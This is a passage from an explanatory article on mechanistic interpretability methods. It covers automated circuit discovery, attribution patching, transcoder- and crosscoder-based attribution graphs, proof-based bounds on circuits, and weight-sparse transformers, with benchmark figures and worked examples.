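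One of the tasks was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, every head in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues show is among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. But ACDC found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, and not at all when it optimised the logit difference. The hand-made circuit, which has 1,041 edges, may contain errors, so agreement with it is an imperfect measure of success.

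For induction, Conmy and colleagues used a smaller language model and prompts such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". They had no complete circuit worked out by hand to compare against, so they measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's predictions. Above 20 edges, ACDC had a slight advantage over two methods adapted from earlier work on removing unneeded parts of networks. Some versions of those two methods also found circuits that seemed to work in control networks without the trained ability to do induction, which suggests that they can find circuits that don't exist. ACDC needed few edges to reproduce induction, but a close match in predictions doesn't establish that those edges are the ones in the two-head account.

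### Scoring all edges at once

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating their results. Let e be the value that passes along an edge and L the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference. The estimate is

effect of patching the edge ≈ (e_altered − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

The formula assumes that the gradient ∂L/∂e stays constant over the full change in e. Two forward passes, one on each input, give the two values of e. A single backward pass, the routine that computes gradients in training, gives the gradients for all edges. The circuit then consists of the edges with the largest estimated effects.

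Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had found circuits by hand. Attribution patching recovered the circuits better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. Attribution patching's success is surprising because its estimates were poor. In a small model that completes code documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as they should have been. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

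For an induction circuit, the estimate can also be far too low, because the softmax is saturated. In the earlier example with ten positions, attention on the correct position would fall from 0.98 to 0.10 without the previous-token head's record, but the estimated drop from the gradient at the original match score of 6 is only 0.13. Using the average gradient at five evenly spaced scores between 0 and 6 gives an estimate of 0.88, which matches the actual drop. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which most newer variants of attribution patching use.

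### How newer methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for such methods, with four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of a model's edges to all of them. They define faithfulness as the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovers, relative to the model with everything patched. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over all sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows a selection:

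| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over five inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Training an on/off mask for all edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | too much memory | too much memory |
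| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The tests did not include ACDC. Averaging the gradients did best overall and needs only about five times as many passes as plain attribution patching. Exact patching did badly on Qwen and was worse than random choice at picking out the right edges in a model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because each run took so long, and that the effect of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

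The scores make methods look better at finding small circuits than they are. All circuit sizes from 0 to 100 per cent of the edges count equally, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1 per cent of the edges and everything from 2 per cent upwards would still score about 0.015. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is 325 edges, nearly five times as many as in ACDC's circuit for the war example.

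*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition on the same benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes correcting the gradient estimate with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

### Backup heads

All these methods can miss a component when others do the same job. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, leads the model to compensate in this way.

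Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the right answer. Attribution patching scores each edge with the other intact, so it may rate both as unimportant and drop them. ACDC removes the one it tests first, then keeps the other because the right answer now depends on it. The resulting circuit works but includes only one of the two mechanisms.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed testing completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model and checking that the two still perform alike. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to remove, so they could try only a few. They found no large gap in performance when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a search designed to find bad cases found a gap of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, in ways they could not easily interpret.

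One remedy is to repeat the patching after each removal, which is how researchers found the backup heads. Another is to train a mask for all edges together, but in the benchmark this did no better than averaged gradients, which score edges separately. Neither method guarantees finding every substitute.

### The choice of replacement values

Results also depend on what replaces a component's normal output. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later components may rely on an earlier one's average output. They also avoided averages over the original sentences, which would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. But on two small transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with values from altered inputs. In the benchmark, circuits found by attribution patching for GPT-2 small's indirect-object task scored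 0.29 with average values and 0.03 with values from altered inputs. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used altered inputs to evaluate the circuits.

They answer the objection by saying that the altered input is part of the question. For instance, replacing a name with a random one tests which components make the model prefer the right name to a random name. Other components may matter for preferring it to the other name in the sentence. This is a reasonable defence of patching, but it means that the circuit for a task is defined only relative to a stated comparison.

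### What passes along an edge

Gross complained to Filan that graphs of learned features show which parts are connected but not what is computed along the connections. The same applies to ACDC's output. A list of 68 edges is a good starting point for an explanation, but a proof would require knowing what each edge does.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, show that one can sometimes tell from the weights what signal an edge carries. They split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream, and measured how strongly each part composes with a later head. For the edges from the S-inhibition heads to a name mover, one or two parts of each head stood out. By scaling a single part of one S-inhibition head up or down, they could make the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what the names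 were, so that edge carries a simple signal about order.

They found similar signals where duplicate-token heads feed the values of S-inhibition heads, but not where previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads. The latter connection is central to the induction circuit and easy to explain in a two-layer model. In GPT-2 small, it may use more directions or take a form that this method doesn't detect.

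### The smallest circuit, and circuits with guarantees

GPT-2 small has far fewer edges than paths, but any subset of the edges could be the circuit. Its 32,491 edges have 2^32,491 subsets, a number with 9,781 digits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analysed such searches with complexity theory and found many versions of the problem intractable.

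The practical reply is to accept a weaker form of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare several:

| What the circuit guarantees | How the number of checks grows | Rough number for 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part is indispensable | logarithmically | 15 |
| No single part can go | with the square of the number of parts | 1 billion |
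| No smaller circuit works | exponentially, if one tries every subset | 2^32,491 |

A circuit can be much larger than necessary even if removing any single part would break it. For example, if three parts add 1, 5 and −5 to a logit, removing either of the last two ruins the result, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a working circuit never stops it from working. One pass through all the parts, as in ACDC, then finds a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without breaking it, though a smaller circuit with different parts may still exist. Under ordinary faithfulness scores, adding parts can stop a circuit from working. A 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head version was 0.46 away.

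A suitable test has to cover whole ranges of inputs and replacement values, so Hadad and colleagues use proofs instead of sampling. They join the network and a candidate circuit into one larger network, then use a verifier descended from the CROWN method to bound the difference between the two outputs. They remove a part only if the verifier proves that this difference stays within a set tolerance for every small change to the chosen images.

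On a network that classifies small colour photographs, ordinary sampling found circuits with an average of 16.5 filters (the network's basic components) in about a quarter of a second, but only 46.5 per cent of them stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. The proven circuits averaged 19.2 filters and took about 50 minutes. On three other image tasks, between 10 and 28 per cent of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance, and the proven ones were again only slightly larger. Proven circuits therefore take far longer to find but need few extra filters, at least in networks this small. For GPT-2 small, a single pass over the edges would need more than 32,000 proofs, and each would require useful bounds through up to twelve layers.

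## Replacing layers with learned features: transcoders and crosscoders

The circuits in GPT-2 small consist mainly of whole attention heads, with the MLPs treated as black boxes. Another way to shorten the analysis is to use learned features as the units. Researchers train a second network to describe the model's internal vectors as sums of a few features, which are directions that often correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the name of an aunt. If one feature can represent work that the model spreads over many layers, analysts have shorter chains to follow.

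The basic tool is a sparse autoencoder, which turns a vector from the model into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector from the nonzero ones. These features describe what a layer's output contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP.

### One feature for many layers

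When each layer has its own autoencoder or transcoder, information that stays in the residual stream for ten layers can still appear as a chain of ten features, each seeming to cause the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example in which a model combines two features into a third. Over five layers, separate autoencoders would find 13 features, while a single autoencoder covering all five, which they call a crosscoder, would need only three. A crosscoder feature can point in different directions in different layers, and the directions of most features they found changed substantially across layers.

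Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the idea to MLPs with what they call cross-layer transcoders. A feature reads the residual stream x^l at a single layer l. The activations of all the features in that layer are

a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)

where JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. Each feature then has a separate output vector for every MLP from its own layer onwards. The predicted output of the MLP in layer l adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

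ŷ^l = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec^{k→l} a^k

Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true MLP outputs, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

Suppose a model recognises "Copenhagen" in layer 1, and several later MLPs only amplify that information. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single feature in layer 1 can supply the outputs of all those MLPs, so the chain becomes one step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Such chains are common because the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over the layers in many models, so normalisation shrinks older information unless later layers keep strengthening it.

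The number of sets of output vectors grows with the square of the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues ran many of their tests on an 18-layer model whose 17 MLPs need 153 sets, and 96 MLPs would need 4,656. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features on a nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 processor.

The shortcut can also misrepresent the model. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model works that way too, the shorter graph omits this reinforcement.

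### Adding up paths without listing them

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed, and add a fixed correction at each layer and position so that every MLP output exactly matches the original. An attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the most likely output tokens.

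The edge from feature s to feature t has weight a_s w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the combined strength of all routes from the output vectors of s to the input vector of t. These routes run through the residual stream and any sequence of attention heads. With the attention patterns fixed, every route is linear, as in the attention-only models discussed earlier. An effect that passes through an MLP must go through another feature, which has its own node. The input to t's threshold function is therefore exactly the sum of the weights on the edges leading into t.

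One backward pass with all the non-linear parts frozen gives every edge into a node, however many sequences of heads connect it to earlier nodes. The compute needed to build the graph thus grows in proportion to the number of active features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used a graph that is linear in this sense to study three circuits in GPT-2 small, including induction.

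For instance, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for outputting the right letter in the right place, and these activate a feature for outputting "DAG". Suppressing the features for one word also suppressed the letter features that depend on them.

Most influence is indirect, and the number of paths through a graph can still grow exponentially. Ameisen and colleagues first convert each edge into a share by dividing its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. Suppose the output gets 40 per cent of its input from feature F and 60 per cent from feature G, and G gets half of its input from F. F's influence on the output is then 0.4 directly plus 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through G, or 0.7 in total.

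If A is the matrix of these shares, A² adds up all paths with two edges, A³ all paths with three, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only lead forwards, so the series ends, and one matrix inversion gives the total. For n nodes this takes at most about n³ operations, even if there are far more paths than that.

With absolute values, opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. In the earlier example of clean-up behaviour, the paths contributing +5 and −5 to a logit would both count as influential. B can therefore be used to rank nodes, but not to measure their net effect.

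The ranking determines which parts of the graph to drop. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt it left 55 nodes, but many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand to make the graphs readable.

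### How closely the replacement follows the original

Without the corrections and with attention patterns allowed to change, the best replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts where the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This replacement used a transcoder with ten million features, about 88 of them active per token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's transcoder.

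The corrected version matches the original on every prompt only because the corrections force it to, so a better test is whether the two models respond alike to a disturbance. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, which is a limitation for a method meant to deal with depth.

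Other tests were more encouraging. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that their interventions are almost bound to confirm direct edges, because the experiments hold attention fixed, as the graph does. The informative test is whether effects further along the chain are as expected.

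Too many error nodes can also keep a graph from explaining a behavior. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

A graph covers only one prompt. The direct weights between features are the same for every prompt, but many connect features that are never active together. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights linked pairs that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. An analyst can check which features are active together and drop the other weights. Someone proving a claim about all inputs would have to show that no input activates both features before dropping a weight.

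### Why the head attends where it does

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out the central step of induction, as it did in the expansion into paths. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from features for "Sally" at the first occurrence to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show the match between the second "Aunt" and the first. They concede that this is a step back from older methods, which could explain the match. For the same reason, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the model copied "B" but not how it picked that option.

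Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step. Before softmax, the score between two positions is linear in the residual stream at each of them. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors v_m with activations a_m at the query position and b_m at the key position, the score is

Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (v_m^T W_Q^T W_K v_n)

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features at each position, that makes 10,000 pairs for each head and pair of positions. That is far fewer terms than in the earlier expansion into paths, because the list of features leaves the origin of each feature to the rest of the graph.

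The scores are useful only if one knows which heads carry a given edge, but the number of sequences of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, since their edges also combine all these sequences. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path within an edge then passes through at most one head, so the edge's attention part splits into one term per head. However, this method loses the linear treatment of MLPs, so an edge that runs through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being studied. It also loses the edges spanning many layers that kept cross-layer graphs short.

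On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end responded to features at the key position that represent names in general and features that represent names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads and removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from their keys only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They suspect that so many heads were needed because other heads compensate, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

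Earlier in the model, another set of heads moves information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as a previous-token head would. Their attention scores came mostly from query features for first names interacting with key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". An ideal previous-token head would instead depend only on position. Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, so it is unclear how much position contributed.

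The prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue" is closer to the textbook circuit. When the model reaches the second "Mary", query features for "Mary" interact with key features for the token after "Mary", which is the match that K-composition provides. Features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other. The cross terms between the two matches are weak, so the head uses at least two independent matches. A proof with a single matching table would have to treat one of them as error.

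These sums explain a score but not the attention itself, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. The method computes those too, but an analyst has to look through them by hand to learn why the head didn't attend elsewhere. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. A score is high when features of the query and the key align within one of these parts.

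### A crosscoder as the outline of a proof

Gross told Filan in 2025 that crosscoders had excited him because they come close to supplying a proof automatically. For the certificates described earlier, a person had to work out the argument for each model. A crosscoder describes every layer in the same format, so one general argument could work for any model that has a crosscoder.

The proof includes a list of the active features and their strengths for every item in a dataset. It then has four parts:

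1. Decode each list into the last layer's activations and apply the unembedding. This gives the loss that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
2. Decode the same list into the first layer and compare the result with the true embedding. The distance between them is the initial error.
3. Bound how much each layer can amplify the error it receives.
4. Bound the new error in each layer, which arises because its features may not act independently.

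Manning-Coe and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, worked out this argument for a simplified model that ignores the sequence of tokens and measures loss as a distance. Let u be the list of feature strengths, D_l the matrix that decodes it into layer l, and f_l the function that the layer computes. If the error before the layer is at most ε_(l−1), then

ε_l ≤ K_l ε_(l−1) + ‖f_l(D_(l−1) u) − D_l u‖

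This is the recursion from the discussion of error bounds, except that K_l now covers the whole layer, including the part that the residual stream carries forward. The last term compares the layer's output on the decoded features with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer.

Computing that term separately for every item would mean running every layer on every item, which saves no computation. The proof instead passes each feature through the layer on its own, adds up the results and bounds the difference between this sum and the result of processing the features together. If the features acted independently, this difference would be zero.

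### What checking the proof would cost

Let N be the number of items in the dataset, C the cost of a forward pass, c the cost of embedding an item, decoding its features and unembedding them, and F the number of features. Gross estimated the cost of bounding the interactions at roughly F² forward passes, because the proof considers every pair of features. The comparison is then

| Method | Rough cost |
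|---|---|
| Run the model on everything | N × C |
| Crosscoder proof | N × c + F² × C |

The proof takes less compute only if N is larger than F² / (1 − c/C). Manning-Coe and colleagues used 1,536 features in their main experiments, so F² is about 2.4 million. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which would make F² 9 × 10^14.

The length of this proof grows only linearly with the number of layers, since the first term doesn't depend on that number and the second is proportional to it. The error bound can still grow exponentially with depth because it contains the product of all the K_l.

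The possible saving in computation is also limited because every item still has to go through the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, that step accounts for nearly a third of the multiplications in a forward pass on a short text, so the proof could reduce computation by at most a factor of about three. In a model of GPT-3's shape, the limit would be a factor of about 280. Unlike the certificate for the largest-number task, this proof handles each input separately instead of treating many as one case, so it could cover a large collection of texts but not all possible texts of a given length.

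Producing the list of features takes a full forward pass for every item, so whoever writes the proof has already done the work of the exhaustive check. As before, Gross doesn't count the work of finding a proof. He suggested that sampling could reduce this work, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability.

Filan asked why pairs of features should be enough when three or five might interact. Gross answered that larger groups would give tighter bounds but longer proofs. With 1,536 features, there are about 1.2 million pairs but 603 million triples. Pairs are the smallest groups that allow a proof to establish which feature is strongest at a given point. Without them, if 100 features were active, each would have 99 error terms, all as large as they would be if the features causing them were the strongest. Gross proposed starting with pairs and adding larger groups only where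 the measured interactions are large.

### One feature per neuron

Manning-Coe and colleagues turned the error from interactions in an MLP into a measurement. For each neuron and each item, they find the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. They treat the neuron as if it responded only to that feature. Any other feature j then adds an error of at most

‖w_k‖ · |u_j (W_1 D e_j)_k|

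where w_k is the vector that neuron k writes to the stream, W_1 is the MLP's input matrix, D decodes features into the MLP's input and e_j picks out feature j. Dividing by the typical size of the residual stream makes layers comparable.

Suppose the dominant feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and two others contribute 0.5 and −0.4. The neuron outputs 3.1 with all three and 3 with the dominant one alone, so dropping the other two causes an error of 0.1. Bounding their errors separately and adding them gives 0.9, because this discards their signs, as it did with the noise matrices in the one-layer model.

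They tested the measure on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. When they trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all other features, this share rose to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92 per cent when they accepted a 25 per cent increase. Pythia models with 14 million to one billion parameters showed similar trade-offs.

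The main result comes from deleting every contribution except the dominant feature's. In the second layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63 per cent of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. The paper's abstract rounds this to 60 per cent of "MLP performance", but both percentages are relative to the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which is already worse than the original MLP. The dominant feature also varies by neuron and token, so the result doesn't mean that one feature explains a whole prediction.

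Depth is a problem here too. Averaged over the crosscoders, the full reconstruction recovered more than 90 per cent of the first MLP's contribution to the loss but only 13 per cent of the last one's. A short proof about the last layer's features would therefore establish little about the model. Stronger penalties can also worsen the reconstruction, and in the second layer one of them reduced its performance to half that of the ordinary crosscoder.

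The penalty can't remove interactions that the model needs. On a network trained for modular addition, reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60 per cent. Each neuron in that network combines at least a sine and a cosine, and the network uses information from both.

The measure seems to pick up real structure. In ablations, it led to much the same conclusions as an established measure whose exact calculation takes exponentially more computation as the number of features grows. Manning-Coe and colleagues also used it to sort features into groups. Given descriptions of some members of a group, a language model picked out another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

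### Why the bound is still empty

Manning-Coe and colleagues get informative bounds for single MLP layers but don't expect any for a whole model. The error terms of current crosscoders are too large. A crosscoder lists features without describing the circuits that connect them, so every interaction that the model relies on counts as error. In their measurements, they also choose the dominant feature separately for each item, and they have not yet extended the proof to allow this.

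Attention and normalisation are further gaps. For attention, they subtract the average activation at each position and train the crosscoder on what is left. A head's attention score then splits into four terms, according to whether the query and the key come from the average or from the features of the particular text. The term with both averages shows the head's preference for certain positions. The term with features on both sides is a sum over pairs of features, as in the work of Kamath and colleagues, and the coefficient for each pair can be computed in advance. In their example, one pair was much stronger than all the others. If most heads are like this, a proof could handle a few pairs exactly and bound the rest. They don't have such a proof yet and haven't worked out how to handle the OV circuit.

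Induction shows why a proof must explicitly account for these pairs of features. At the second "Aunt", a crosscoder can correctly list a last-layer feature for saying "Sally", so the claimed loss is low. But that feature depends on a match between an early-layer feature at that position and a feature at an earlier position, so no single early-layer feature at the second "Aunt" determines it. A proof that assumes features act independently would have to count the whole prediction as error.

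### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides up the model's weights instead of its activations. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. A component can include parts of several layers, and of attention as well as MLPs, so a previous-token head and the induction heads that use it could in principle form one component. Ameisen and colleagues mention attribution-based parameter decomposition among the alternatives that have had initial success at small scale. Components that sum exactly to the weights would make a proof easier because they leave no reconstruction error. We would still have to prove that the components not needed for an input can't change the answer, which is again the problem of structureless noise.

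## Training models so that their circuits stay small

The methods described so far look for better ways to analyse a trained model without changing it. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he doesn't expect proofs about models as companies deploy them, unless a proof amounts to running the model on every input and merging a few nearly identical cases. He was more hopeful about models changed to fit a partial interpretation. Where the stakes are extremely high, developers might be willing to make such changes, though he expects the work to be very difficult.

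### Removing noise from a finished model

Gross's first step is to fine-tune a model (train it further) until the structureless noise is small enough to handle in a proof. Gross and colleagues had already suggested in their 2024 blog post training a model to match an explanation once the explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs.

In the model that finds the largest number, one could remove some of the noise without any training, though this is an illustration and not a published result. The table of attention scores, W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E, is close to rank one. One could replace W_Q^T W_K with a product of two vectors, u v^T, chosen so that W_E^T u v^T W_E equals the rank-one part of the table. The new table is exactly the column W_E^T u times the row v^T W_E, so there is no remainder to bound, and computing the column and row takes about 4,100 multiplications. If Gross remembers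 correctly that the model works at least as well with the rank-one part alone, the replacement does not reduce accuracy. The proof that uses the least computation on attention scores, which guaranteed only 31.6 per cent accuracy, should then guarantee roughly 70.2 per cent, the same as the proof that multiplies out the whole table.

Gross told Filan that he was advising projects on fine-tuning networks for this purpose. The projects don't appear to have published any results, so there are no figures for accuracy and proven bounds before and after fine-tuning.

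One danger is that the supposed noise is part of how the model works. A commenter on the blog post suggested testing this by replacing the noise with random numbers that have similar statistics. The team replied that in the largest-number model, the bound on the real noise was about four standard deviations worse than for random noise. For modular addition, they had very preliminary evidence that random noise worsens the bounds about as steeply as worst-case reasoning does. They concluded that only a narrow range of explanations leaves a remainder that is truly noise but can't be proved harmless. If so, fine-tuning a model to match an incomplete explanation may remove something the model needs, though a fall in accuracy would at least show that the explanation was incomplete.

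Another commenter proposed adding random noise inside the model during both training and use. The model could then rely only on signals that stand out from the noise, and an analyst could ignore anything much weaker than the noise. This would make hidden structure less likely, but a worst-case proof would still have to bound the small terms.

### Arranging overlaps that must stay

Fine-tuning can't simply remove noise that another circuit needs. Gross's second step therefore rearranges the weights that produce this noise, so that a short argument can bound their interference. His example is the nearly perpendicular random vectors discussed earlier. A proof has to compare them pair by pair, which means 1.25 billion comparisons for 50,000 vectors.

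A systematic choice makes the check unnecessary. In four dimensions, take the four vectors with a single 1 and three zeros, and add these four:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Two vectors in the same group have an overlap of 0, and two vectors from different groups have an overlap of ½ or −½. The same construction in 1,024 dimensions gives 2,048 vectors with overlaps of at most 1/32, about a fifth of the largest overlap expected among that many random vectors. A proof can use this limit without computing the overlap of any pair.

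Gross imagines treating other parts of a network in the same way, so that what happens to work on average works systematically. He doesn't describe a method. Doing this would be harder than in the example because a trained model's vectors aren't interchangeable. Related words often have similar embeddings, and the model may use that similarity.

### Keeping most weights at zero

It may be easier to train a new model with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which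 discourages the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. They gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They then froze the weights and trained only the switches, to reduce both the task loss and the number of active nodes. Nodes that were switched off were fixed at their average value over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

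The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model, when the two models had equal loss on their training data. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single non-zero weight:

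1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
3. The head's query is always positive at the last position, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

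The two neurons and the two head dimensions have 41 edges to the rest of the model, 9 of which are in the circuit. A proof about this mechanism would have to account for the other 32 and for everything else that affects the two logits. By comparison, one neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 connections to the residual stream.

Another circuit, which tracks whether a program defined the variable "current" as a set or a string, closely resembles the induction circuit. A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of the value assigned to it. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with the copied name and copies the type to the last position. This is K-composition, but the second head retrieves a type instead of the next token. The two heads use seven query, key and value dimensions with 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues believe that the model works this way,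 but describe the circuit as only partially interpretable.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in a dense model. This is encouraging for proofs, which have to account for every weight.

Wider models gave a better trade-off between performance and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues kept the number of layers constant in that comparison. Their results therefore don't show how circuit size grows with depth.

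### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, largely reproduced the finding that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits, using simple English sentences, though the difference was less consistent on one of three tasks. It then showed that pruning can produce misleading circuits.

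In one test, the pruned model had to output "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this pairing, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for choosing between "she" and "he" had about 10 nodes. In this smaller circuit, the important head spread its attention evenly over the text, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

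Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero because they used the wrong rule.

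These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training, a point also made in the post. The post's pruning also set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

A commenter pointed out that pruning can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter suggested keeping the circuit's nodes and letting an adversary choose which of the others to remove. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit noise in individual inputs. This comes closer to what a proof requires.

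### Fewer connections between positions

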